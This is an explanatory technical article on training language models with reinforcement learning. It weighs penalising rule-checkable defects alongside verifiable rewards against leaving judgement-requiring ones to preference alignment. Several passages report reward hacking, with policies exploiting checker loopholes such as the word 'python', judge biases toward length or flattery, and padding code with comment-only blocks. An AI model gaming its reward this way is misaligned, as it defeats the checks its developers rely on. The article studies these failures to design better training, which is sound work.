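# Rule-checkable and judgement-requiring defects in reinforcement learning: which to penalise during training and which to leave to preference alignment

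## What the principle says and the background it needs

Many developers of large language models train them partly by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. A program compares each answer with a known solution or runs it against tests, and training makes successful outputs more likely. This improves correctness, but other qualities of the text can get worse because the reward does not depend on them. A model may switch between languages, get stuck repeating text, break its own formatting or talk down to the user. These are *defects*, properties of an output that its developers do not want, whether or not the output solves the task.

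Developers often sort defects by how they can be found. If a fixed program can find a defect, developers reduce the reward slightly for it during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If finding it takes judgement, they leave it to a separate preference alignment stage, in which people or other models compare whole outputs. This principle has no settled name, and it appears mostly as a practice in laboratories' technical reports, seldom as a tested claim.

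Suppose a school student asks a model for the sum of the first fifty odd numbers. The model correctly answers 2,500, but its response switches from English to Chinese for two sentences, repeats a paragraph word for word, opens a formula with a dollar sign that it never closes, and ends by remarking that anyone who had paid attention in class would have seen this at once.

A program can catch most of this. It can find the open formula by counting dollar signs, the repeat by comparing paragraphs as strings, and the Chinese by checking the script of each word. The script check would also flag a good reply to someone who had asked for a translation, so the developer has to know which prompts to run it on. These defects are *rule-checkable*, meaning that a fixed program can detect them from the output with few errors. The condescension is a *judgement-requiring* defect, meaning that a person,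 or a model used in place of a person, has to read the output in context to detect it. "Obviously" is harmless between two mathematicians but rude to a struggling fourteen-year-old, and a sentence can be condescending without containing any suspicious word.

### From a prompt to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the *policy* is the model, or more exactly the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Sampling from those probabilities until the text ends gives one complete output, called a *rollout*. The same prompt gives different rollouts on different tries, and the method depends on that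 variation.

The rollout then receives a reward, which is a number. In the simplest arrangement, the finished rollout earns a single score and no token before the last earns anything. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes such a scheme behind the reasoning models of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, in which a correct solution earns 1 and anything else earns 0. This score is the *task reward*. When a program computes it, it is also a *verifiable reward*. The online textbook *RLHF Book* traces the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to work on the Tülu 3 models in autumn 2024. For mathematics, developers ask for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and match it against the key. For code, they run tests. The distinction between verifiable and other rewards is not perfectly clear, since *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical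 report on a reasoning model, lists both an AI judge and a symbolic-algebra library among the means of comparing an answer with the reference.

The update then changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring rollouts become more probable and low-scoring ones less. A widely used method for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each rollout against others for the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, define the *advantage* of rollout i as

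A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of the whole rollout, a negative one pushes it down, and a clipping rule keeps single updates from going too far. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question and 32 questions per training step. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to supply the baseline that GRPO gets from the group.

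Suppose that two of four rollouts for the student's question reach 2,500 and two do not, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. One of the correct rollouts is the flawed answer above and the other is clean, but both get +1. Every token in a rollout shares one advantage, so training reinforces the Chinese sentences, the doubled paragraph and the insult as strongly as the clean explanation.

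If a checker subtracts 0.2 from the flawed rollout's reward for its repeated paragraph, the rewards become 0.8, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become about +0.77, +1.21, −0.99 and −0.99. Training still favours the flawed answer over a wrong one, as its developers want, but it favours the clean answer more. This kind of term is called an *auxiliary reward*, which developers add to the task reward to shape how the model does the task.

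### Learning a reward from comparisons

No such checker exists for condescension, so developers fall back on comparison. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one from scratch. A *reward model* turns many such choices into a score. It is usually a language model whose output layer developers have swapped for one that gives a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The standard way to fit it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

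P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l is the one they rejected. Equal scores give y_w a 50% probability of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself.

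The choices can come from a model instead of people. Guo and colleagues built the 66,000 pairs for their helpfulness reward model by asking an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which of two responses was better. They asked four times per pair, ordering the responses at random, and kept a pair only if the averaged scores differed by more than 1. Developers can also skip the fitted reward model and prompt a language model to grade outputs directly, often against a written list of criteria called a *rubric*. Microsoft AI uses these graders, called *judges*, alongside its reward model because it can change their instructions quickly, without collecting new preference data or retraining.

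A reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and a policy that trains against it for long enough may arrive at text that scores well and reads badly. That is *reward hacking*: the measured reward goes up and the thing it was meant to measure does not. The usual brake is a penalty for drifting from a *reference model*, typically the model as it stood before this stage. Liu and colleagues write the aim as maximising

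E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the probabilities of the policy π have moved from those of the reference π_ref, and τ sets the strength of the brake. The same penalty can accompany verifiable rewards. DeepSeek used a light one, with a coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the anchor moved too. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the report on a Korean and English model, drops the penalty altogether for training agents, on the grounds that it can suppress diversity.

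*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on a fixed set of pairs to favour the chosen response over the rejected one by more than the reference model does. The loss again comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, with r replaced by a scaled log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. Pan and colleagues call such methods efficient and stable, but note that the pairs stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. A *preference stage* is a training stage whose signal comes from comparing whole outputs, whether through a reward model, a judge or DPO pairs.

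### Two choices inside one principle

The principle is to use small auxiliary rewards during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to penalise defects that a deterministic rule can detect, and to leave defects that need judgement to a preference stage. In the student's case, the Chinese text, the repetition and the unclosed formula lower the reward during reinforcement learning, and the preference stage deals with the insult.

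That sentence joins two decisions. A developer can choose whether a rule or a judgement detects a defect, and separately whether to penalise it alongside the task reward or in another stage. There are arguments for the usual pairing. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, cites the danger that a reward model's noise "could dominate the gradient signal". But the mathematics doesn't require this pairing. The GRPO formula accepts any number as r_i, whether it comes from a bracket counter or a judge, and a preference stage can subtract a rule penalty from a reward model's score.

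Some laboratories also penalise judgement-requiring defects during reinforcement learning, or rule-checkable ones during preference alignment. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for software engineering, describes rule penalties for duplicated text, garbled characters and failed tool calls. The same reinforcement learning framework includes a judge model, which checks the agent's whole record of actions against a rubric for faults such as skipping the regression tests after a fix. The developers argue that hard-coded rules for such faults would generalise poorly and could punish valid exploration. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* describes using rules in both stages. Training on verifiable rewards includes auxiliary terms for format, language and repetition, much as the principle recommends. The later preference stage keeps rule terms alongside the reward model, including a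 penalty for replying in a language that is absent or rare among the preferred responses to that prompt.

| | Together with the task reward | In another stage |
|---|---|---|
| A rule detects the defect | Mixed languages in the reasoning: the language-consistency reward in *DeepSeek-R1* | Replies in the wrong language: the penalty beside the reward model in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* |
| Judgement detects the defect | Poor testing habits in a coding agent: the rubric-guided judge in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Unhelpful or badly styled answers: the reward model in the helpfulness and safety training of Microsoft AI |

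The principle recommends the top-left and bottom-right cells. Practice follows it loosely, and Microsoft AI's report has an entry for every cell. The laboratory combines the task reward with language and length terms in each of its training runs. In the run for coding and tool use, it supplements test results with AI feedback on how well an agent interpreted its task. A separate run for helpfulness and safety uses a reward model, but it also applies rule penalties to responses whose length falls outside an acceptable range, because rubric-guided judges tend to push length upwards. A laboratory can follow the principle for one defect and depart from it for another, so it makes more sense to ask at which stage it handles each defect than whether it "uses" the principle.

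A reward described as rule-based can still depend on judgement. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) add what they call rule-based rewards to a reward model's score, but no program checks their rules. A reasoning model explains why one response beat another, and further prompts condense the explanations into a short list of rule-like statements. A small language model then judges whether a new response satisfies each statement. When they put the same questions to that model 100 times at a sampling temperature of 1, its answers matched the majority answer 83.6% of the time on one rule set and 82.5% on the other. They interpret this as a high degree of consistency, which it may be for a judge, but a program that counts brackets gives the same answer every time. Their method therefore belongs in the table's judgement row, as does any "rule" that needs a reader to apply it.

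### DeepSeek-R1 as the early template

The DeepSeek-R1 report, published in January 2025, set the pattern. The *RLHF Book* credits DeepSeek-R1 with popularising reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Microsoft AI describes its own language term as similar to DeepSeek's. Guo and colleagues describe two models in the report, R1-Zero and R1. The shortcomings of R1-Zero, the simpler model, explain most of R1's design.

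R1-Zero started from a base model with no fine-tuning on example answers. Its reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format, and the format term required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. The team did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have required more compute and complicated the pipeline. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But the text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. The team suspects the mixing came from the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. The format term could not correct it because mixed-language text between the right tags still satisfied the rule.

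The team trained R1 from the same base model in four steps. They first fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with rule rewards and a new reward term for language. Next they fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples covering reasoning, writing and other general tasks. Finally, they ran a second stage of reinforcement learning that added preference rewards.

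The language-consistency reward is the number of words in the target language divided by the total number of words in the chain of thought. The team added it directly to the rest of the reward. Although it can range from 0 to 1, it contributes only modest differences to the advantage, because most rollouts are mostly in one language and the average in the published chart stays above 0.85 even without the reward.

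The paper reports that the language reward caused a "slight degradation in the model's performance". The supplement to the version published in *Nature* in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives more detail, from a comparison on a model of 7 billion parameters. Language consistency got steadily worse over training without the reward but held steady with it. With the reward, results on the mathematics benchmark were comparable and results on the coding benchmark were slightly lower. The often-repeated claim of a small loss in accuracy therefore rests on one coding benchmark and one model about a hundredth the size of R1, and the team shows the drop only as a pair of curves, without a number. The team accepted the drop because readers prefer text in one language.

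The second reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps and included general prompts with preference rewards only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues explain that training for more steps on the model-based preference signal may lead to reward hacking. A chart in the *Nature* supplement shows an example from a run of about 700 steps, in which the helpfulness reward rises while the share of programming-contest problems that the model solves falls.

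Even here the split was not complete. In that last stretch, responses to reasoning prompts were still scored by rules, while responses to general prompts received a reward model's score plus the format term. The language term was added in both cases. The judgement-based signal and the task reward were therefore used in the same stage but on different prompts, which the two columns of the table do not quite show.

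The team tested the model after each step, and a few of the scores are useful to compare. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard are benchmarks in which a language model compares answers to open-ended requests. The Codeforces figure is a rating like those of human contestants.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After first fine-tuning | After first RL stage | After second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
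| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

At first sight, these results fit the principle. The first RL stage, which uses only rule rewards, raises mathematics by 15 points but does little for the preference benchmarks, and ArenaHard falls. The final stage raises the preference benchmarks by 17 and 25 points and mathematics by less than 2.

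But a careful reader of the table might caution against relying on it too heavily, for two reasons.

The first 1,300 steps of the final stage used no preference reward, and the team reports no scores from the point where that reward was introduced, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from the last 400 steps. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the same stage, more than in either of the two previous stages. The benchmarks also resemble the reward, because DeepSeek-V3 produced the preference pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. A policy trained on such verdicts should do well when another language model judges it in much the same way.

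The team also did not train a version with preference rewards from the start, or one that kept them for all 1,700 steps, so the order of R1's stages worked but was not compared with these alternatives. Readers have since suggested other reasons for the order. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), holds that preference rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. That may be right, but it differs from DeepSeek's reason. Guo and colleagues worried about how long a policy trains against a learned reward, and a short period of preference training would address that worry equally well early or late.

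## Why judgement signals are often kept out of the first stage

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the training that follows pretraining, comes closest to defending the principle explicitly. Deterministic programs score every answer in its first reinforcement learning stage, which covers mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. Most of the prompts (83.5%) ask for a boxed answer that a program can match against a short key. The developers call this reward "binary, low-noise, and programmatically auditable, which is why this stage runs early". This explains the order of the stages, but it concerns the task reward and doesn't address what to do about a rude or rambling answer.

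*Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, is closer to the usual pattern. In early runs, the model mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The developers translated a tenth of their English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward whenever a classifier found the same language in all three parts of the text it checked. The model then kept to the user's language with little mixing and did as well as before on reasoning tasks. The developers justify the extra reward by saying that users dislike mixed text, but this does little to explain why it belongs in the first stage when a reward for tone does not.

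The rest of the case consists of four arguments: rare defects give a sparse signal, judges are noisy, a single score is ambiguous, and GRPO's reward rescaling can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Developers have stated versions of the first three in scattered remarks, though not always as reasons for keeping judgement out. The fourth is an inference from the GRPO formula, and none of the reports discussed here gives it as a reason.

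### Rare defects and silent groups

GRPO learns by comparing rollouts for the same prompt. If all 16 rollouts in a group are clean, a penalty for repetition changes nothing. If all 16 repeat themselves, the penalty lowers every reward by the same amount and the advantages stay as they were. The penalty teaches something only when the group contains both kinds. If every rollout has the same chance p of containing the defect, the probability of a mixed group of size G is

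1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If 0.5% of rollouts have the defect and each group has 16 rollouts, 7.7% of groups would contain both flawed and unflawed rollouts. With 32 questions per training step, as in DeepSeek-R1, two or three groups per step would provide a training signal about the defect, and two or three of the 512 rollouts would be flawed.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team that handle images and text, names three defects that persist at low prevalence: inappropriate language mixing, excessive repetition and formatting errors. It calls general reinforcement learning a "sample-inefficient" way to correct them. The team therefore collected prompts known to provoke these defects and trained on them, which made the penalties frequent. If 20% of rollouts on such prompts were flawed, a figure chosen here for illustration, 97% of groups would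 contain both flawed and unflawed rollouts, and the average group would contain about three flawed ones.

The remedy works because defects cluster. Suppose that 2.5% of prompts produce a defect a fifth of the time and the rest never do. The overall prevalence is still 0.5%, but a developer who draws prompts at random now gets a mixed group only 2.4% of the time, less often than the first calculation suggested. A developer who knows which prompts produce the defect can draw only from those and get a mixed group almost every time. Magistral's translated problems may have helped in a similar way, since a model that tends to reason in English has more chances to go wrong when the question is in French.

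Sparsity is a weak reason, though, for keeping judgement out of the first stage. A program can largely detect all three defects on the Qwen team's list, and when a defect never appears in a group of replies, checking by program gives no more training signal than using a judge. The team also applied its remedy later than the principle would suggest. Its first reinforcement learning stage, on tasks with deterministic checks, penalises only replies in a different language from the prompt. The special prompts come in the second stage, which also handles preference alignment and takes rewards from both rules and judges. The team doesn't report how common the defects were before or after, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

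The one advantage of rules here is that they are cheaper to run. A program can scan millions of logged outputs overnight and list the prompts that lead to repetition. A developer could use a judge to look for condescension in the same way, but it would cost more, and most of what it flagged would be false alarms.

### False alarms

Suppose a judge catches 90% of the rollouts that contain a defect and wrongly flags 5% of those that do not. If 0.5% of rollouts contain the defect, 10,000 rollouts include 50 flawed ones, of which the judge catches 45. It also flags about 498 of the 9,950 clean ones, so only 45 of its 543 flags, or about 8%, are right. The table compares this judge with a program that misses as many defects but wrongly flags only one clean rollout in 10,000. All the error rates are illustrative.

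| Detector | Prevalence | Correct flags per 10,000 rollouts | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| Program | 0.5% | 45 | 1 | 98% |
| Judge, on prompts that provoke the defect | 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

False flags cause nearly all the harm. With the judge, 59% of groups of 16 would contain at least one flag, although only 7.7% contain a defect. The last row shows that the Qwen team's remedy would also help here, because the same judge's flags are far more likely to be correct where the defect is common.

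This worry led the developers of Mellum 2 to do without a reward model. They say every prompt in their training set has an unambiguous programmatic check, yet their scoring system also includes a language-model judge for free-form outputs, so it still relies partly on a model's judgement. They give the danger as a reason for the design but report no measurement of it.

There is a good reply to the noise argument. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a checker that awards 1 or 0 and sometimes gets it wrong. They then work out how the share p of bad outputs for a prompt changes as GRPO training goes on:

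dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, σ(p) is the standard deviation of the checker's rewards, and J is the true-positive rate (the share of good outputs that earn the reward) minus the false-positive rate (the share of bad outputs that earn it). Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether bad outputs die out (J > 0) or take over (J < 0). If J is zero, there is no systematic change.

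If an output earns a reward of 1 when the judge above does not flag it, then 95% of clean outputs and 10% of flawed ones earn the reward, and J is 0.85. Training would push in the right direction even though 92% of the flags are wrong, because a flawed output is still 18 times as likely as a clean one to be flagged. Most of the false flags fall more or less at random among clean outputs and cancel out over many updates.

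The judge's errors do slow training down. At 0.5% prevalence, J/σ is about 3.8 for this judge and 14.2 for a perfect detector, so the judge removes the defect at roughly a quarter of the speed. The gap widens later in training. In the same model, the share of bad outputs eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the checker never rejects a good output, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting a rare defect by a further factor of ten therefore takes ten times the total training time with false alarms, and about three times without them. For a defect that is already rare, a developer may care most about how fast training removes it, rather than whether it would eventually do so. The theory covers a single reward of 1 or 0, so applying it to a small penalty alongside a task reward is an extrapolation.

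Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with randomly corrupted rewards. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But in these finite runs, noise lowered the final accuracy even when J was positive. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, report that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of good programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of bad ones, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

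Other results in the survey are mixed. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% with no flips. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though J is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower progress.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the difference. They trained both models on mathematics and logic puzzles, using correct rewards, random rewards and several other faulty signals.

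| Model and benchmark | Before training (%) | Correct rewards (%) | Random rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 |

Random rewards have a J of zero and should teach a model nothing, yet they raised Qwen's mathematics score by 17 points, while Llama's fell. Wu and colleagues conclude that noisy rewards help mainly when the model can already do the task, measured by whether it succeeds at least once in several attempts. If so, some of the apparent tolerance of noise comes from skill the model already had. A developer who wants a style that the model almost never produces should not count on that tolerance.

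The errors discussed so far are random. When an error depends on some feature of the output, the policy can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems, in which a model reached 85.6% accuracy with a sound checker. When the checker also accepted any wrong answer that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a loophole that worked only half the time. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs. A judge of tone that consistently favoured flattery or length would be a serious problem even if it were right nine times in ten (a later section covers how policies find such biases).

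Rules can have loopholes too. In the same line of experiments, a checker that wrongly rejected answers in English taught the policy to answer in Chinese, which is one of the defects that developers use rules to remove. Still, rules tend to make safer errors. On MATH-500, by the survey's figures, a rule-based answer checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which makes J about 0.90. A language-model checker wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. By the theory, both should work, but the second more slowly. The survey also cites a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. These figures are for checking answers that are objectively right or wrong, and a judge of condescension may not do as well.

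Noise in a judge's scores is a convincing reason to keep the judge out of the first stage if it has biases that the policy can exploit, but a much weaker reason if its scores are only imprecise.

### One number for several causes

Suppose a judge gives the student's answer from the previous section 0.6 out of 1. The reward is that single number, whether the answer lost marks for the insult, the doubled paragraph or a thin explanation.

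Adding a judgement to the task reward makes the training signal even less clear. The table shows four rollouts in which correctness and tone vary independently. A correct answer earns 1, and a good tone adds either 1 or 0.2. The last three columns show the GRPO advantages.

| Rollout | Task reward only | Tone at full weight | Tone at one-fifth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, rude | +1 | 0 | +0.78 |
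| Wrong, polite | −1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Correct, polite | +1 | +1.41 | +1.18 |
| Wrong, rude | −1 | −1.41 | −1.18 |

When politeness is rewarded at full weight, the correct but rude answer and the wrong but polite one receive the same total reward, and neither affects the update. The model then learns only from answers that are both correct and polite, or neither, and these can't show which quality was rewarded. The average advantage of a correct answer also drops from 1 to 0.71, so the training signal for correctness is weaker. At one-fifth weight, the average drops only to 0.98, which is a good reason to keep extra terms small.

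The arithmetic is the same whoever or whatever scored the tone, so two rule penalties combined in one reward are just as hard to tell apart. But a developer can log each rule separately and see, for example, that repetition fell in week two while language mixing did not, which a single overall score from a judge would not show.

Training can also tolerate considerable ambiguity about why a rollout earned its reward, so each rollout does not need a label explaining it. If politeness raises the reward a little and varies independently of everything else, polite rollouts will score slightly higher on average over thousands of groups, and training will reinforce politeness. Ambiguity causes problems when qualities are correlated. If long answers are more often correct and the judge also gives long answers higher scores, the model's answers will get longer, and averaging over more rollouts will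 not show how much of the length was useful.

*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly makes a version of the ambiguity argument. It teaches a model to answer, check its own answer and then revise it, and it splits the reinforcement learning into two stages because training every part together produced "entangled learning signals". The first stage rewards format, accuracy of the first answer and accuracy of the self-check, and it updates the model only on the tokens in the first answer and the self-check. All three rewards are rule-based, so signals can become entangled even without a judge. Restricting a reward to the tokens it concerns is a way to separate the signals, whether the reward comes from a rule or a judge.

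Developers sometimes want to combine judgement signals with other training signals. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, the laboratory uses the same reward to penalise both complying with unsafe requests and refusing harmless ones. It weighs these faults by the severity of the possible harm and trains on them with the same reinforcement learning infrastructure as capability. Both faults take judgement to detect. It makes sense to penalise them together, because if training penalised only one, the model could avoid the penalty by committing the other.

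The most useful experiment on this question comes from the training of Thyme, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that writes short programs to crop, enlarge or rotate an image before answering a question about it. Its developers began with a reward for correct answers and formatting, then tried adding three others. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored two of them. For the *consistency* reward, it assessed whether the answer followed from the last 500 characters of the reasoning. For the *process* reward, it scored the quality of the text and logic in the full reasoning. The *code* reward was the share of Thyme's programs that ran without error. Each of these three rewards counted only if the answer was correct.

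| Reward | Average over seven benchmark scores | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 63.59 | – |
| With consistency (judge, narrow question) | 65.68 | +2.09 |
| With process (judge, broad question) | 62.91 | −0.68 |
| With code (program) | 64.54 | +0.95 |

The developers blame the failure of the process reward on its subjectivity, which made it easy to exploit. That is consistent with the case for keeping judgement out, but the best of the three additions also came from a judge, in the same stage of training and from the same model. The two rewards differed in the question the judge had to answer. "Does this answer follow from this reasoning?" has a fairly definite answer, and a low score has one likely cause, whereas a score for overall quality can be low for many reasons.

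The code reward was mechanical and precise, but the model responded by writing code it did not need, including blocks that contained only comments. The developers say the reward brought no gain, although its average in their table is above the starting point. These are single scores with no margin of error, so a change of less than a point could easily be chance. The result for consistency is larger, and it suggests that whether a question is narrow or broad may matter as much as whether a program or a judge answers it.

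### When every answer is right

The last argument concerns GRPO groups in which every rollout earns the same task reward. Without extra terms, every reward in such a group equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Suppose that all four rollouts for a prompt are correct and a detector penalises one of them by 0.2. The rewards are 0.8, 1, 1 and 1. Their mean is 0.95 and their standard deviation is 0.087, so the advantages are −1.73 for the penalised rollout and +0.58 for each of the others. If the penalty is 0.02 instead, the rewards are 0.98, 1, 1 and 1. The differences from the mean and the standard deviation are both ten times smaller, so the advantages are still −1.73 and +0.58.

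This holds in general. If a penalty of any size λ falls on k of the G rollouts in a tied group, both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are proportional to λ, which cancels and leaves

A(penalised) = −√((G − k) / k), A(clean) = +√(k / (G − k))

With one penalised rollout out of 16, the advantages are −3.87 and +0.26. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it makes no practical difference unless the penalty is tiny too.)

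A penalty has a much smaller effect in a group where some answers are wrong. If two of the four answers are correct and a detector subtracts 0.02 from the reward for one of them, the two correct answers get advantages of about +0.98 and +1.02. That gap is 0.04, compared with 2.31 in the tied group. A developer who chooses a small penalty so that it can never compete with correctness gets that result in mixed groups but loses control of the penalty's effect in tied ones.

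Tied groups also become more common as the model improves. If it answers a question correctly half the time, a group of 16 answers is almost never all correct. At 90% accuracy, 19% of groups are all correct, and at 99% accuracy, 85% are. The extra terms may therefore supply most of the signal on the easier prompts late in training.

This is useful when the rule is accurate, because the model has already learned to solve the problem and the program can use a group that would otherwise provide no training signal to teach it to stop repeating itself. It is risky with a noisy judge. The judge described earlier, with its 5% false-flag rate, would flag at least one rollout in 59% of these groups, and would usually be wrong. Each false flag that is the only flag in its group gives a good rollout an advantage of −3.87.

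The problem is worse with judges that give graded scores, because their scores are rarely exactly equal. Suppose a judge rates four equally good answers 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69. Those differences may mean nothing, but if the task rewards are tied, the advantages become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the differences are random, they will average out, though some training will be wasted. If they reflect a slight preference for longer answers, training will reinforce that preference as strongly as if it were a large one.

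This amplification may have contributed to the failure of Thyme's process reward. Thyme used groups of four answers and divided by the standard deviation, so whenever all four were correct and well formatted, the judge's scores alone decided the update. Thyme did not test this explanation. Amplification would also have strengthened the consistency reward, which helped, so it cannot explain the failure by itself.

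The training of MiniCPM-V 4.5, another vision-language model of about 8 billion parameters, allows this kind of amplification by design. In a single stage, it combines rewards for accuracy and format with a repetition penalty and the score of a reward model trained on human preferences. Before adding the reward model's score, it subtracts the mean for each prompt, divides by the standard deviation and halves the result, so the score has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every group of rollouts. An accuracy reward of 1 or 0 has the same standard deviation when half the rollouts are correct. When 15 of 16 are correct, the accuracy reward's standard deviation falls to 0.24, and the reward model has about twice the influence of the accuracy reward.

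These developers had the reward model score only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. In preliminary experiments, scoring long chains of reasoning with the reward model led to worse alignment and unstable training, which they attributed to the chains being unlike anything it had learned from. They give no numbers for those experiments. Their solution is still instructive because they dealt with an unreliable judgement by changing what the reward model read, while keeping that judgement in the same stage as the rules.

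Developers can also remove the amplification by not dividing by the standard deviation. Mellum 2's developers do this, following a variant of the method called Dr. GRPO. They subtract the average of the other rewards in the group from each reward. In the tied group of four, a penalty of 0.2 then gives an advantage of −0.2, and a penalty of 0.02 gives −0.02. A noisy judge with a small weight would therefore have only a small influence. The dynamics argument counts against combining noisy judges with the formula in *DeepSeek-R1*, but it is weak when a laboratory has changed that formula.

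The same mathematics applies when every answer in a group is wrong, and even an accurate rule can then cause trouble. If four rollouts fail and a program penalises one, the other three each get an advantage of +0.58, and training makes those three failures more likely. On hard tasks this may be the only signal the model receives for a long time. *RLVP* (2026), a study of penalties for agents that carry out sequences of actions, shows that policies can end up doing nothing as a result. It recommends penalising specific bad actions that a program can verify, such as running a destructive command, but never a mere lack of progress, because a model can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps at all. It also pairs each penalty with a reward for the correct behaviour, and starts training with a few scripted demonstrations so that there is some correct behaviour to reward.

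## Sorting defects and building the checks

The case for keeping judgement out of the first stage depends on how often a detector raises false alarms and whether a model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Developers can find out much of this before training starts. The procedure below uses repetition in written answers as an example.

1. Describe the defect in one sentence: "The answer repeats a passage it has already given, and the repeat serves no purpose." A program can find the repeat but can't tell whether it has a purpose, so the sentence already shows where a rule may fall short.
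2. Write the simplest check that could work, such as flagging any answer that contains the same paragraph twice.
3. Compare its flags with labels from people, and count false alarms and misses separately.
4. List the legitimate exceptions. Songs have refrains, code often contains identical lines, and a proof may restate its claim at the end.
5. Ask what the cheapest way to silence the check would be. Here, a model could change one word in each copy.
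6. Assign the defect to a rule, to judgement or to both. A rule can handle exact copies and close variants, while a judge deals with an answer that makes the same point three times in fresh words.

For the third step, false alarms are easy to count because people need to read only the outputs that the check flags. If a developer runs the check over 100,000 logged outputs, and readers find no defect in 12 of the 60 it flags, the check raises about 12 false alarms per 100,000 outputs. Misses take more work to find because they are among the unflagged outputs. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a person has to read about 200 random outputs to find one flawed one, so it makes sense to look where misses are likely, such as just below the threshold.

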